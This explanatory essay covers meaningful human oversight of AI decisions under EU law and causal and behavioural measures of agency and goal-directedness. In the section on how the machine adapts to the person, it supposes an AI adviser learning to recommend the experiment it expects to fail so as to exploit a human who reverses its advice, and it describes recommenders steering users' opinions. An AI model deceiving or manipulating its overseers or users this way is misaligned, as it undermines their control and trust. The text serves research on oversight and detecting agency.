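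The follower shows why it helps to keep the categories apart. If she has evidence about the experiments and ignores it, the failure is human, and training might fix it. If her employer has given her only the recommendation, she is doing the best she can, and the failure is in the workflow.

Chiodo and colleagues also argue that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a system's output and deciding who is responsible for it. Each real query forces the machine to put part of what it is doing in terms a person can understand, so a system with many queries is less of a black box. But each answer changes the machine's next question, and each question changes how the person thinks about the next answer, so after a long exchange it may be impossible to tell which contribution caused a harm, even with a complete log. With an endpoint action, the machine's part is opaque, but it is clear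 who made the final choice.

An investigator can use a log of an involved interaction for some experiments, such as rerunning the machine with one of the person's answers changed. But the machine might then ask questions that she never faced, and no log contains her answers to those. I find the trade-off plausible for this reason, although the paper gives only an informal argument for it. The clear responsibility at the other end can also be misleading, since knowing who pressed the button at the desk is not enough to establish who determined the choice.

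When it is hard to establish who caused a harm, Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts borrow from British rulings on mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Victims had often worked for several employers, and no doctor could tell whose asbestos had caused the disease. The courts held liable every employer that had materially increased the risk, sometimes in proportion to how long the victim had worked there. A similar rule for AI could make a company liable for overworking its reviewers or training its system on badly biased data, so that the human in the loop would not bear all the blame.

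### What European law asks of the person

Two provisions of European law depend on what the human contributes. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while the systems are in use. Choosing between two laboratory experiments would not ordinarily trigger either provision, so in this example A and B are two job applicants.

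Baum and Laux think the wording of Article 22 naturally calls for a gate. But a person who rubber-stamps every decision is still a gate, so an employer could put the follower at the desk and truthfully say that a human took part in every decision. On their reading, Article 14 requires more. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system, and in a position to intervene, to reduce the risks substantially. They treat this role as a special kind of switch, since the overseer's job is to watch the process from outside and correct it when necessary.

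A gate can also serve as an overseer, but Baum and Laux warn that the two roles conflict. Someone whose clicks keep the process moving has less distance from it than someone who only watches. If no second person is available at the desk, they suggest having an independent person review the pattern of decisions at a higher level, or having the system flag judgements that differ from an independent benchmark.

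The Court of Justice of the European Union has made rubber-stamping a weaker defence under Article 22 than the wording suggests. SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company, calculated the probability that people would repay loans and passed the scores to banks, which decided whether to lend. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision, because the banks relied on it so heavily. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the banks appeared to perform an endpoint action but had "slipped back" to trivial monitoring. They accepted applicants above a certain score and refused those below it, which a program could have done.

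Applied to the desk, this reasoning changes the follower's classification. She always presses the button the AI recommends, so her case also reverts to trivial monitoring, even though both buttons work. This fits the intuition that she isn't steering, but it fits poorly with the definition of a real query, which considers every answer a person might give, not just the ones she does give. The random overrider still seems to belong in the same class as the informed chooser, because no fixed rule maps the recommendation to her press, although a program with a random-number generator could replace her.

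Chiodo and colleagues want regulators to ask for at least an endpoint action, and preferably an involved interaction, to meet the law's requirements for "meaningful" and "effective" human involvement. They argue that the banks could not have routinely approved a series of real queries, some of which would have had no yes-or-no answer. That argument is weaker now that an AI system can suggest answers to open questions as easily as to closed ones. Drawing the person further into the computation is also in tension with the advice of Baum and Laux, who value her distance from it. Neither paper includes a test of its advice on people, but experiments on undue reliance are relevant to both.

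Legislators are considering changes to the GDPR, but Article 22 applies in its current form until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agree on them. The European Commission's original proposal would have relaxed the conditions for automated decisions, according to *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), a critical account by a digital-rights campaigner. An early Council compromise text appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by her organisation, EDRi. The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and talks can begin once the Parliament adopts its own, as Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported in late November.

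Article 14 does not yet apply. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses the AI Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. A private employer that put its hiring desk into service before December 2027 would come under Article 14 only if it significantly changed the design after that date. A public authority would have until 2 August 2030 to comply, whether or not it changed anything.

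## A causal test of which part adapts when the world changes

The follower, the random overrider and the informed chooser have the same buttons, so classifying them by interface groups them together. They differ in how they would behave if the desk worked differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world in another way.

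A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as a purpose-made plug, but it is not an agent under this definition, because it would be the same size even if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its price to maximise profit, by contrast, would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described agents as systems moved by reasons, and the definition puts his idea in a form that an experimenter could check.

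An earlier definition, by Laurent Orseau and colleagues in 2018, counts a system as an agent if knowing its objective allows a shorter description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that a single choice between two options is too short to compress, and that a definition based only on actual behaviour could count the rock as an agent. Both problems arise at the approval desk, because each press is a choice between A and B, and a follower with a good adviser behaves much like an expert.

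### A mouse on ice

In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Reaching it is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0. The expected values of the two choices are:

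- Right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- Left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

A mouse that wants cheese therefore goes right. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, the two values swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. Making the floor so slippery that the mouse lands on the wrong side three times in four has the same effect, because the mouse must now aim left to have a good chance of landing on the right. If the experimenter makes both changes at once, the mouse should go right again.

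In general, the advantage of going right is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), where p is the probability of not slipping and q is the probability that the cheese is on the right. Here it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The mouse has a reason to change direction only if this number changes sign. An experimenter who raised the chance of slipping only from 0.25 to 0.4 would see no change in behaviour and might wrongly conclude that the mouse was not an agent.

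The mouse also has to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine it playing many rounds and learning only from earlier ones. A change that lasts through every round gives it a chance to adapt. Lifting the mouse into the left-hand square in a single round, after it has finished learning, changes its position but not its rule.

### Variables for how the world works

A mechanised causal model pairs every ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which represents how the ordinary one depends on its causes. In the example, the mouse's choice is paired with its decision rule, its position with the slipperiness of the floor, and whether it gets the cheese with the cheese's usual location. An arrow from slipperiness to the decision rule means that changing the slipperiness would change the rule even if everything else stayed fixed.

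Causal modellers commonly assume that mechanisms don't respond to one another. The physical law relating altitude to temperature, for example, is the same in a mountainous country as in a flat one. An agent breaks this assumption because its decision rule responds to other mechanisms, and the method detects these responses. Mechanism arrows can form loops, as when two players each adapt to the other's strategy.

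The mouse's rule responds to both the slipperiness of the ice and the location of the cheese, but the mouse cares about its position only as a way of getting cheese. The experimenter can show this by handing out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that knows this no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice. The experimenter can also check that the mouse acts for the sake of consequences by dropping it into a random square whatever it chooses. Its choice then has no effect, so it has no reason to adapt to the location of the cheese either.

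These two cuts define what the paper calls a terminal edge. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it meets both conditions:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's when the variables that W directly affects stop depending on W.
- V's mechanism no longer responds to W's when the variables that V directly affects stop depending on V.

A terminal edge therefore runs from something an agent values for its own sake to the rule the agent uses to pursue it. In the mouse example, the edge from the cheese's location to the decision rule is terminal, but the edge from slipperiness is not.

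### From experiments to agents

Algorithm 1 builds the mechanised graph from experiments:

1. Take two variables, hold all the others fixed and vary one of the pair. If the other ever responds, draw an arrow to it. Repeat this for every pair in both directions.
2. Check that each ordinary variable has exactly one mechanism, and report an error if not.
3. For each arrow from W's mechanism to V's, cut W off from its effects. If V's mechanism still responds, mark the arrow as terminal.
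4. Cut V off from its effects instead. If V's mechanism still responds, remove the mark.

Algorithm 2 then identifies the agents. It labels a variable a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal edge, a utility if its mechanism sends one, and a chance variable otherwise. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, directly or through a chain. The mouse example has one terminal edge, so the algorithm finds one agent with one decision and one utility.

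The mouse's six variables give thirty ordered pairs to test. In a comment on his summary of the paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, zac_kenton (2022) estimated that the work grows with the square of the number of variables. That estimate counts only the pairs, but the algorithm as written also tests each pair under every combination of values of the remaining variables. With ten two-valued variables, there would be 2^8, or 256, combinations per pair. The paper notes that faster methods exist if the experimenter is willing to make more assumptions.

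Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the correct description of a system under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions affect something it values, and separate agents do not share a utility.
2. Every agent chooses the best available policy in every situation, including after every intervention.
3. An agent chooses between equally good policies by a fixed order, so it never switches without a reason.
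4. Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

No real person satisfies the second assumption. When some of the assumptions fail, the method can still detect a decision if the model includes something the person is trying to affect and her rule responds to the experimenter's changes, but it may also produce false positives.

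The first assumption causes more trouble for human-AI systems. The paper considers an assistance game, in which a robot helps a person whose preferences it can learn only by watching her choices. Because the two share one utility, Algorithm 2 assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues think Algorithm 1 still produces the correct graph and the error arises in Algorithm 2. An auditor who ran both algorithms on a person and a perfectly loyal assistant would learn that the system contained an agent, but not which of the two was steering it.

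### The actor and the critic

Actor-critic methods are a standard family of reinforcement-learning algorithms with two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each possible action would bring, and the actor chooses an action. In the paper's one-step version, the action A affects the state S of the world, and the state determines the reward R. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, Y = Q(A), rather than the reward itself. The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which reaches its maximum of zero when the prediction is exact.

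Suppose action 1 brings a reward of 10 and action 2 a reward of 4, and the critic predicts both correctly. The actor chooses action 1. Someone then changes how actions affect the state, so that action 1 brings a reward of 2 and action 2 a reward of 10.

1. With the critic's predictions fixed at 10 and 4, the actor continues to choose action 1. Its own utility is still 10, although the reward has fallen to 2.
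2. The critic's utility has fallen from 0 to −(2 − 10)² = −64. With the actor's rule fixed, the critic does best to lower its prediction for action 1 to 2.
3. The actor now compares predictions of 2 and 4, and switches to action 2.
4. Action 2 brings a reward of 10, so the critic raises that prediction from 4 to 10. Neither part then has any reason to change.

The mechanised graph therefore has an arrow from the state's mechanism to the critic's rule and another from the critic's rule to the actor's, but none directly from the state's mechanism to the actor's rule. It also has terminal edges from the mechanism of Y to the actor's rule and from the mechanism of W to the critic's. Algorithm 2 correctly identifies two agents with different utilities.

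The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano noticed that an apparently reasonable diagram of this system shows only the critic as an agent. The standard analysis of that diagram implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward, although it is in any ordinary sense. The algorithms would have ruled out the diagram by showing that the actor also adapts.

A person who trusts an adviser may resemble the actor, with the adviser as the critic, though the paper does not apply the example to people. The person changes her rule only in response to the adviser's rule, which responds to the world. If the adviser's rule were held fixed, she would carry on as before when the world changed. Without that test, an observer who saw her change course every time the world changed might think she was adapting to the world.

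The match isn't exact. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, whereas most people who take advice want the real result. They therefore have a reason to stop listening if they discover the advice is bad. The follower at the desk also sees a new recommendation on every run, so her presses can change while her rule, "press what the AI recommends", stays the same. This means she adapts even less than the actor does.

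### Reversing the desk

Suppose that on each run at the approval desk, the laboratory's readings favour one of two experiments, and until now the favoured experiment has always succeeded and the other has always failed. The AI interprets the readings correctly 90% of the time, and the informed chooser always does. Then a supplier changes a chemical, and from that day the favoured experiment always fails and the other succeeds. The laboratory tells everyone, but the AI's rule stays the same because the method holds every rule fixed except the one under test.

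The informed chooser reverses her rule. When the readings favour A, she now presses B. The follower and the random overrider carry on as before. A fourth person, the trusting follower, obeys the AI only because she believes it is reliable. When she hears the news she stops obeying and, having no other evidence, tosses a coin. Expected successes in a thousand runs are as follows:

| Person | Before the change | After it, same AI | After it, AI retrained |
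|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 900 | 100 | 900 |
| Random overrider | 820 | 180 | 820 |
| Informed chooser | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Trusting follower | 900 | 500 | 900 |

Advice that is wrong nine times in ten is as informative as advice that is right nine times in ten. If the trusting follower realised this and pressed the button the AI didn't recommend, she could get 900 successes even with the unchanged AI. She has adapted in either case. The change also distinguishes the two people whose logs were identical. The random overrider still disagrees with the AI on 10% of runs, but the informed chooser now disagrees on 90%.

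For the informed chooser, the method identifies the button as a decision and the result as its utility. For the follower and the random overrider, it identifies the button as a chance variable, like the mouse's slippery floor. If the model also includes the AI's training, and that training rewards successful runs, the recommendation becomes a decision whose utility is the result. The only agent is then on the machine's side and acts through the person, which is the situation *Cyborgism* warned about.

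The test also distinguishes the two followers whom *Cyborgism* left indistinguishable, one who obeys the AI because obeying works and one who obeys out of habit. If neither has evidence of her own, only the news that the AI has become unreliable reveals the difference. Planting a few wrong recommendations would not, because both followers would accept them all.

The trusting follower passes the test because her rule responds to the AI's reliability, but she does not steer from day to day. The AI still determines which button she presses on every ordinary run. She also depends on someone other than the AI to tell her about failures. If all news of the results reached her through the AI, she might never learn that she should stop following it.

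The reversal does not change anyone's goals. A companion test that changes what the person wants and checks whether the system follows would show more about whose goal the system serves.

### How the machine adapts to the person

An auditor can also hold the world fixed and change the person's rule to see whether the AI adapts. Kenton and colleagues analyse a system whose decisions a human can override and find a causal arrow from the override's mechanism to the system's rule. A system that pursues a result will generally do worse if it ignores how people modify its choices.

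Suppose the random overrider becomes so suspicious that she reverses 70% of recommendations. An honest AI would then produce 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% successes. If the AI recommended the experiment it expected to fail, the figure would be 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 66%. Training that rewarded only successful runs would favour dishonest recommendations. The person would still press every button, but the AI would have learned to compensate for her reversals.

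The paper finds a similar problem in a proposal for safer content recommenders. The system would maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. But developers commonly build such a model from past clicks. If people start to react differently to what they see, the predictions change, and so does the system's rule for choosing content. A chain of mechanism arrows then runs from how content alters users' opinions to what the system shows them. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence on the user.

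An ordinary causal diagram looks the same whether or not this chain exists. They conclude that researchers can trust an incentive analysis based on such a diagram only if no mechanism other than a decision rule responds to another mechanism.

### The choice of variables

The method's output also depends on which variables the modeller includes. The paper gives an example with three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. When the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If she leaves out only correctness, the blueprint is still the decision, but the thermometer becomes its utility.

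This sensitivity could reverse the verdict on the follower at the approval desk. An auditor might record the readings, the button and the result but leave out the AI. If the supplier then changes the chemical and the developers retrain the AI, the follower's presses reverse. In the auditor's model, the button adapts to the change, so the method marks it as a decision and the follower appears to be making an informed choice. To avoid this mistake, the auditor must include every adviser whose rule might have adapted.

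A simpler model can still be correct. Without the critic's variables, the model of the actor-critic system contains one agent that acts to obtain reward. zac_kenton expected, without proof, that combining variables would usually preserve the presence of agency, though not the number of agents. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) prove that this one-agent description is valid. They count a simple model as valid if the permitted changes to the detailed model's mechanisms have the same results, after translation into the simple model's terms, as the corresponding changes to the simple model.

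In the detailed model, the actor maximises the critic's prediction and the critic maximises accuracy. Neither has the reward as its utility, but together they pursue it. One commenter on *Cyborgism* suggested that a human and an AI might form a system with a goal neither had at the start. The actor-critic system is a proven, though very simple, example made of two machine parts. Similarly, if a person tried to maximise her AI adviser's score, and the AI sincerely tried to predict some measure of success, she could end up pursuing that measure.

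Any variable perfectly maximises a utility that never varies, so definitions of this kind trivially count everything as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore count an agent as non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms, which excludes the follower and the random overrider. They also prove that combining rules that never respond to anything, such as those of a frozen AI and a follower who obeys out of habit, cannot produce a non-trivial agent. This result holds if the simple model preserves what the combined variable observes and every change to the simple model's mechanisms corresponds to some change in the detailed one.

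How well a group can be modelled as a single agent also depends on how it combines its members' choices. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, voting on pollution levels. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new results by treating each country as a single agent. Compared with always predicting the original result, the error was 88.6% lower when the median vote set the level, but 9.3% higher when a randomly chosen citizen set it. The simulation is a deliberately simple proof of concept, but it shows that collective agency can be a matter of degree.

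### What counts as a rule

Ryan Carey, commenting on zac_kenton's post, argued that the definition works only after someone has sorted the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms. For a physical system, someone must decide what counts as a policy and which of the policy's causes represent the effects of its actions, since the actions themselves come too late to influence the policy that produced them. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of its desire to save the queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the paper did more to show that identifying agents is hard than to show how to do it.

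Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replied that repetition gives a natural way to sort the variables. The paper's example is a program that repeatedly chooses between slot machines. Its rule in round two depends on what it chose and won in round one, which depended on how the machines pay out. If the modeller removes the choice and payout of round one, a direct arrow remains from the payout mechanism to the later rule. Merging the mechanisms of the two rounds gives the mechanised graph. At the desk, too, a mechanism is whatever stays fixed within a run but can change between runs.

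This answers Carey's question about policies for tasks that repeat. It helps less with one-time decisions, and the modeller still has to choose which events to record.

Everitt answered that evolution would have produced a different reflex under other conditions, so he attributed the reflex to "an agentic decision by evolution". Similarly, a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. Rewiring a heater to cool the room would not change an existing thermostat, so the thermostat alone is not an agent under the paper's definition. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat.

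He contrasted such systems with "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, while an ant probably doesn't quite qualify. He called these ideas half-developed, but they fit the habitual follower well. If her employer trained her to obey the AI, and would have trained her differently had the AI been unreliable, then her rule reflects the employer's agency. She may have only inherited agency at the desk while being a proper agent in the rest of her life.

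Carey's question about representations is harder, but a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Everitt, which Levine explains, helps answer it. The experimenter tells an agent about each change to its environment and records its policy. If the agent's utility is known and its responses are always nearly optimal, the recorded policies determine an approximately correct causal model of the parts of the environment that affect the utility. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for agents that pursue a flexible range of goals, without assuming that they have such models. Neither result requires the experimenter to look inside the agent. Levine notes that the Richens and Everitt theorem also leaves open whether the agent represents the model internally, and if so how.

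The proof finds the points at which an agent switches from one action to another, and the same method can measure how much a follower at the desk trusts the AI. Suppose that, before the supplier's change, the experimenter varies the probability that A is the good experiment and announces it each time. The trusting follower believes the AI is right 90% of the time, so when it recommends A, she should press A only if the announced probability is above 10%. If she believed the AI was right 70% of the time, she would switch at 30%. The habitual follower never switches, but the trusting follower's switching point shows how reliable she thinks the AI is, assuming she values success with either experiment equally.

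In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov argued that there is no clear boundary between ordinary variables and mechanisms. In the recommender example, the system's model of the user is an ordinary variable, but he thought it was clearly a mechanism for the user's original preferences. He also rejected the assumption that mechanisms stay fixed within a single interaction, because people can change their policy after one event and other people can plan for this. For example, a trusting follower might stop trusting the AI for good after one explosion.

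Everitt's criterion of repetition works as a convention here, but Leventov is right that it does not reveal a natural boundary. A practical response is to state the timescale. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, a 2023 follow-up by several of the same researchers, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree and propose measuring how quickly and effectively a system responds to changes on different timescales. An auditor could then report whether a reviewer changes her rule within a day of learning about a fault or only after a month of failures.

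Another commenter asked how many resources the method would require. Everitt replied that its main value was conceptual, and that whether practical algorithms existed was "almost irrelevant". When someone pointed out that the paper repeatedly mentions real systems and empirical data, he conceded that he had put this too strongly, but maintained that the main benefit comes from knowing the experiment could be run in principle. An experimenter could easily reverse a simulated desk, but a hospital cannot reverse which drug cures its patients, so it would have to use a simulation or ask its doctors what they would do.

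### Frozen policies and prompts

Most reinforcement-learning systems stop learning when training ends. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the trained policy is generally not an agent, because it won't adapt if its actions start having different results, but that the training process is one, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. Leventov objected that most people think of an agent as a physical thing, not as a thing combined with the history of its creation.

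The distinction matters for any rule about which systems to avoid. A frozen policy can pursue a goal very competently as long as the world resembles its training environment. If a regulator banned only systems that pass the test after training, the ban would exempt such a policy, however much harm it did. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues say that anyone looking for goal-directed behaviour often needs to examine the process that created the system as well as the system itself.

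Language models are a harder case because their weights usually stay fixed while people use them, but the text in a prompt can change what they do. If the laboratory writes in the prompt that the favoured experiment now fails, the model may start to recommend the other one. MacDermott and colleagues use Dennett's four kinds of adaptation: evolution, experience, planning and learning from others. They think language models probably belong to the last and highest kind, partly because people can teach them some things in the prompt.

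Whether this counts as a change of policy depends on how broadly one defines the policy. The announcement reverses the policy if it covers only how the model turns each day's readings into a recommendation, but not if it includes the model's response to every possible prompt. Under the broader definition, however, the informed chooser's policy does not change either, because she was already disposed to press B when the readings favour A if she heard that the results had reversed. Anyone who says that the announcement changed her rule should say the same of a model that responds in the same way.

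*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an agent as a map from interventions to policies. The habitual follower's map gives the same policy whatever happens to the world, while the informed chooser's gives a different policy after the reversal. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) suggests a graded alternative, an information measure of how much an agent's observations affect its choice of policy. A large effect would not be enough to show goal-directed adaptation, because an agent could also change its policy in useless ways.

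*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* distinguishes executing a policy from generating one while the system is running. It describes a continuum from fixed procedures, through policies with adjustable settings and then planners, to systems that generate policies without a fixed limit. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) gives an intermediate example, a robotic gripper that adjusts its policy when one of its parts becomes less responsive. When a system generates its policy only after it receives a task, there is no finished policy to inspect beforehand, so an inspector must examine the system that generates it.

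An experimenter applying the causal test to a language model should describe the change in the chemical and leave the model to work out what to do. Telling it to "recommend B whenever the readings favour A" would test only whether it obeys. The experimenter should also try the second cut, by telling the model that nobody will act on its recommendation. If the model believes this and still gives the correct answer, it is behaving like an oracle that answers correctly whether or not its answers have any effect, rather than adapting in order to affect the result.

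The model can also adapt only to changes that it detects or that someone tells it about. Suppose the habitual follower types the news of the reversal into the prompt and then keeps pressing whatever the model recommends. If the model adapts perfectly, she gets 900 successes in a thousand runs again. In a causal model containing only the readings, the recommendation, the button and the result, she has not adapted. But if the auditor adds her message as a variable, and she would send it only when it could help the experiments succeed, then the message is her decision even though the button is not.

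## Measures of how well a goal predicts behaviour

To run the causal test, an auditor has to change how the world works, or at least convince people that it has changed. Many auditors can only observe, so several researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness from behaviour, by how much assuming that a system has a goal helps an observer predict what it does. The result is usually a matter of degree, unlike the causal test's yes or no.

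### The intentional stance

The idea comes from Dennett, who distinguished several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, the observer uses the laws of physics and what she knows about how the thing is built. In the design stance, she relies on what its maker built it to do. In the intentional stance, she treats it as a rational agent and predicts that it will do what makes sense given its beliefs and desires. In Dennett's view, an observer may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps her predict it.

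People already take the intentional stance towards AI. Levine notes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. The traditional objection is that the goal belongs to the operator, not the software. Levine accepts this for calculators and compilers, but finds the stance increasingly useful for AI agents.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use three of Dennett's examples to show when the intentional stance helps. Newton's laws directly predict the parabolic path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the shape of the path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical rule "start heating when the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a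 neural network that can play well without searching ahead. Saying that this network wants to win is much shorter than describing it mechanically, which would mostly mean listing a great many apparently arbitrary numbers.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. The observer begins by giving equal probability to two hypotheses. If the system is a device, some table maps what it observes to what it does. If it is an agent, it has a goal, takes a best action for that goal with probability 1 − ε, and makes a mistake with probability ε. The observer doesn't know which table, goal or error rate is the right one, so she averages over all of them. Let M_d be the average probability of the observed behaviour if the system is a device, and M_g the average if it is an agent. By Bayes' rule,

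P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Suppose an observer watches the follower at the approval desk for ten runs, in which the AI recommends each experiment five times. If success is the only possible goal and every error rate is equally likely, the probability that an agent makes ten best presses in a row is the average of (1 − ε)^10, which is 1/11. A device needs two table entries, one for each recommendation. If every probability of pressing A is equally likely for each entry, the five identical presses for each recommendation have probability 1/6, and all ten presses have probability 1/36. The probability that the follower is an agent is therefore (1/11) / (1/11 + 1/36), or about 77%. After a thousand such runs, it is 99.6%.

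Another observer might describe devices by whether the button matches the recommendation. One table entry is then enough. It predicts ten matches with probability 1/11, as the goal does, so the probability that the follower is an agent stays at 50% however long the observer watches. The follower's behaviour has not changed, so the result at the desk depends on how the observer describes devices as well as on the person. The paper's subtitle calls this a relative definition of agency.

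Orseau and colleagues ran experiments in which a triangle moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle chooses a direction based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. This gives 24 situations and about 10^14 possible tables assigning a direction to each situation. Described as an agent, the triangle heads for one of the balloons. They report that some paths fit the device description better and others fit the agent description better. A triangle that switches target balloons can still count as an agent, as long as it does so rarely.

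They also consider an observer who allows every device that a computer program could describe and gives shorter programs more weight. One such program is a general planner that works out the best action for any goal. Every agent is then also a device, and describing it as a device adds at most the length of the planner to its description. To restore the distinction between agents and devices, they suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run.

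### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as the degree to which a utility function helps to predict a decision, compared with guessing at random. MEG uses an ordinary causal model, so the analyst doesn't have to choose which variables to label as mechanisms, a choice that can change the result of the causal test.

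The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a variable to treat as the decision and a utility function that it might be serving.
2. For every level of expected utility that some policy could reach, find the policy that reaches it with the most entropy. Together these form the maximum entropy policy set.
3. Find the member of the set that best predicts the actual behaviour.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a uniform guess from the accuracy of that prediction.

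The set of policies covers every level of expected utility because an agent can pursue a goal even if it does so poorly. The analyst chooses the most random policy at each level to avoid assuming anything about the system beyond how well it performs.

In symbols, the score of a policy π for a utility function U is

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ].

Here π′ ranges over the maximum entropy policy set. The sum runs over the decisions D, Pa_D is the set of variables with arrows into D, and |dom(D)| is the number of options at D. E_π is the average over the situations that arise when the system follows π. An analyst who doesn't have the policy but has full records of what the system observed and did can average over those records instead.

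For a single decision, the policies in the set have a simple form. The probability of an option d in situation s is

π′(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]),

where β measures rationality. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the policy settles on the best one. Mistakes become rarer as they become more costly, whereas the agents in Orseau and colleagues' method make every mistake equally often.

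MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right, each with probability 1/2. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. With β = log 2, the model policy goes towards it with probability 2 / (2 + 1/2) = 0.8, which matches the mouse exactly. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is

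0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

A uniform guess has a log-probability of log(1/2) = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable as β goes to infinity, and scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats. The mouse that is right four times in five therefore gets less than a third of the maximum score.

### Three proved properties

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the score. A measure should behave this way because, by a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern that Levine explains, a person's preferences among gambles fix her utility function only up to a positive multiplier and a constant. A score that depended on either would partly reflect the analyst's choice of units. MacDermott and colleagues' result holds because these changes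 relabel each level of expected utility but don't change which policies reach the same level, so the maximum entropy policy set is the same.

The simpler method of fixing β at 1 and plugging in the utility function fails because the result depends on the utility function's scale. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the average log-probability is −0.13. Doubling the utility changes it to −0.018, although the mouse behaves the same way.

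The multiplier in MEG may also be negative, which the classical theorem does not allow. Multiplying by −1 turns the goal of getting the cheese into the goal of avoiding it, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely a level of performance is to be an accident. For anyone who disagrees, they suggest making the score negative when a policy does worse than random.

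The second property is that the score is bounded. It is never below zero, because the analyst can always choose the uniform policy from the set. It is never above the sum of log |dom(D)| over the decisions, because no log-probability exceeds zero. Random behaviour scores the minimum, and a uniquely best or uniquely worst policy scores the maximum. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, so scores from long and short tasks are not directly comparable.

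According to the third property, a system scores zero for any utility function it cannot affect, because every policy then reaches the same expected utility and the set contains only the uniform policy. If someone cut the wires behind the desk so that a coin toss chose the experiment, all three people would score zero for success, however carefully they pressed.

### When nobody knows the goal

An analyst may suspect that a content recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences but not know in which direction. MEG is then the highest score achieved by any utility function in a chosen class, which can include every function of a set of target variables. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three functions: one that favours getting it, one that favours missing it, and one that is indifferent.

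The choice of targets can determine the score. Suppose a machine fetches tea on half of its trips and coffee on the other half, and always brings what somebody ordered. If the drink is the only target, no fixed preference between tea and coffee predicts the machine's choices better than chance, so the machine scores zero. If the order is also a target, the goal "bring what was ordered" predicts every trip, and the machine scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note more generally that a system that takes instructions may appear goal-directed only when the targets include the instruction.

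A high score also doesn't identify a unique goal. In the earlier example, the person at the desk preferred a success with B, so she pressed B every time. She matches the recommendation on half the runs, and she scores zero when the target is success and 0.69 when the target is which experiment runs. Someone who pressed B every time because she believed only B works would get the same scores.

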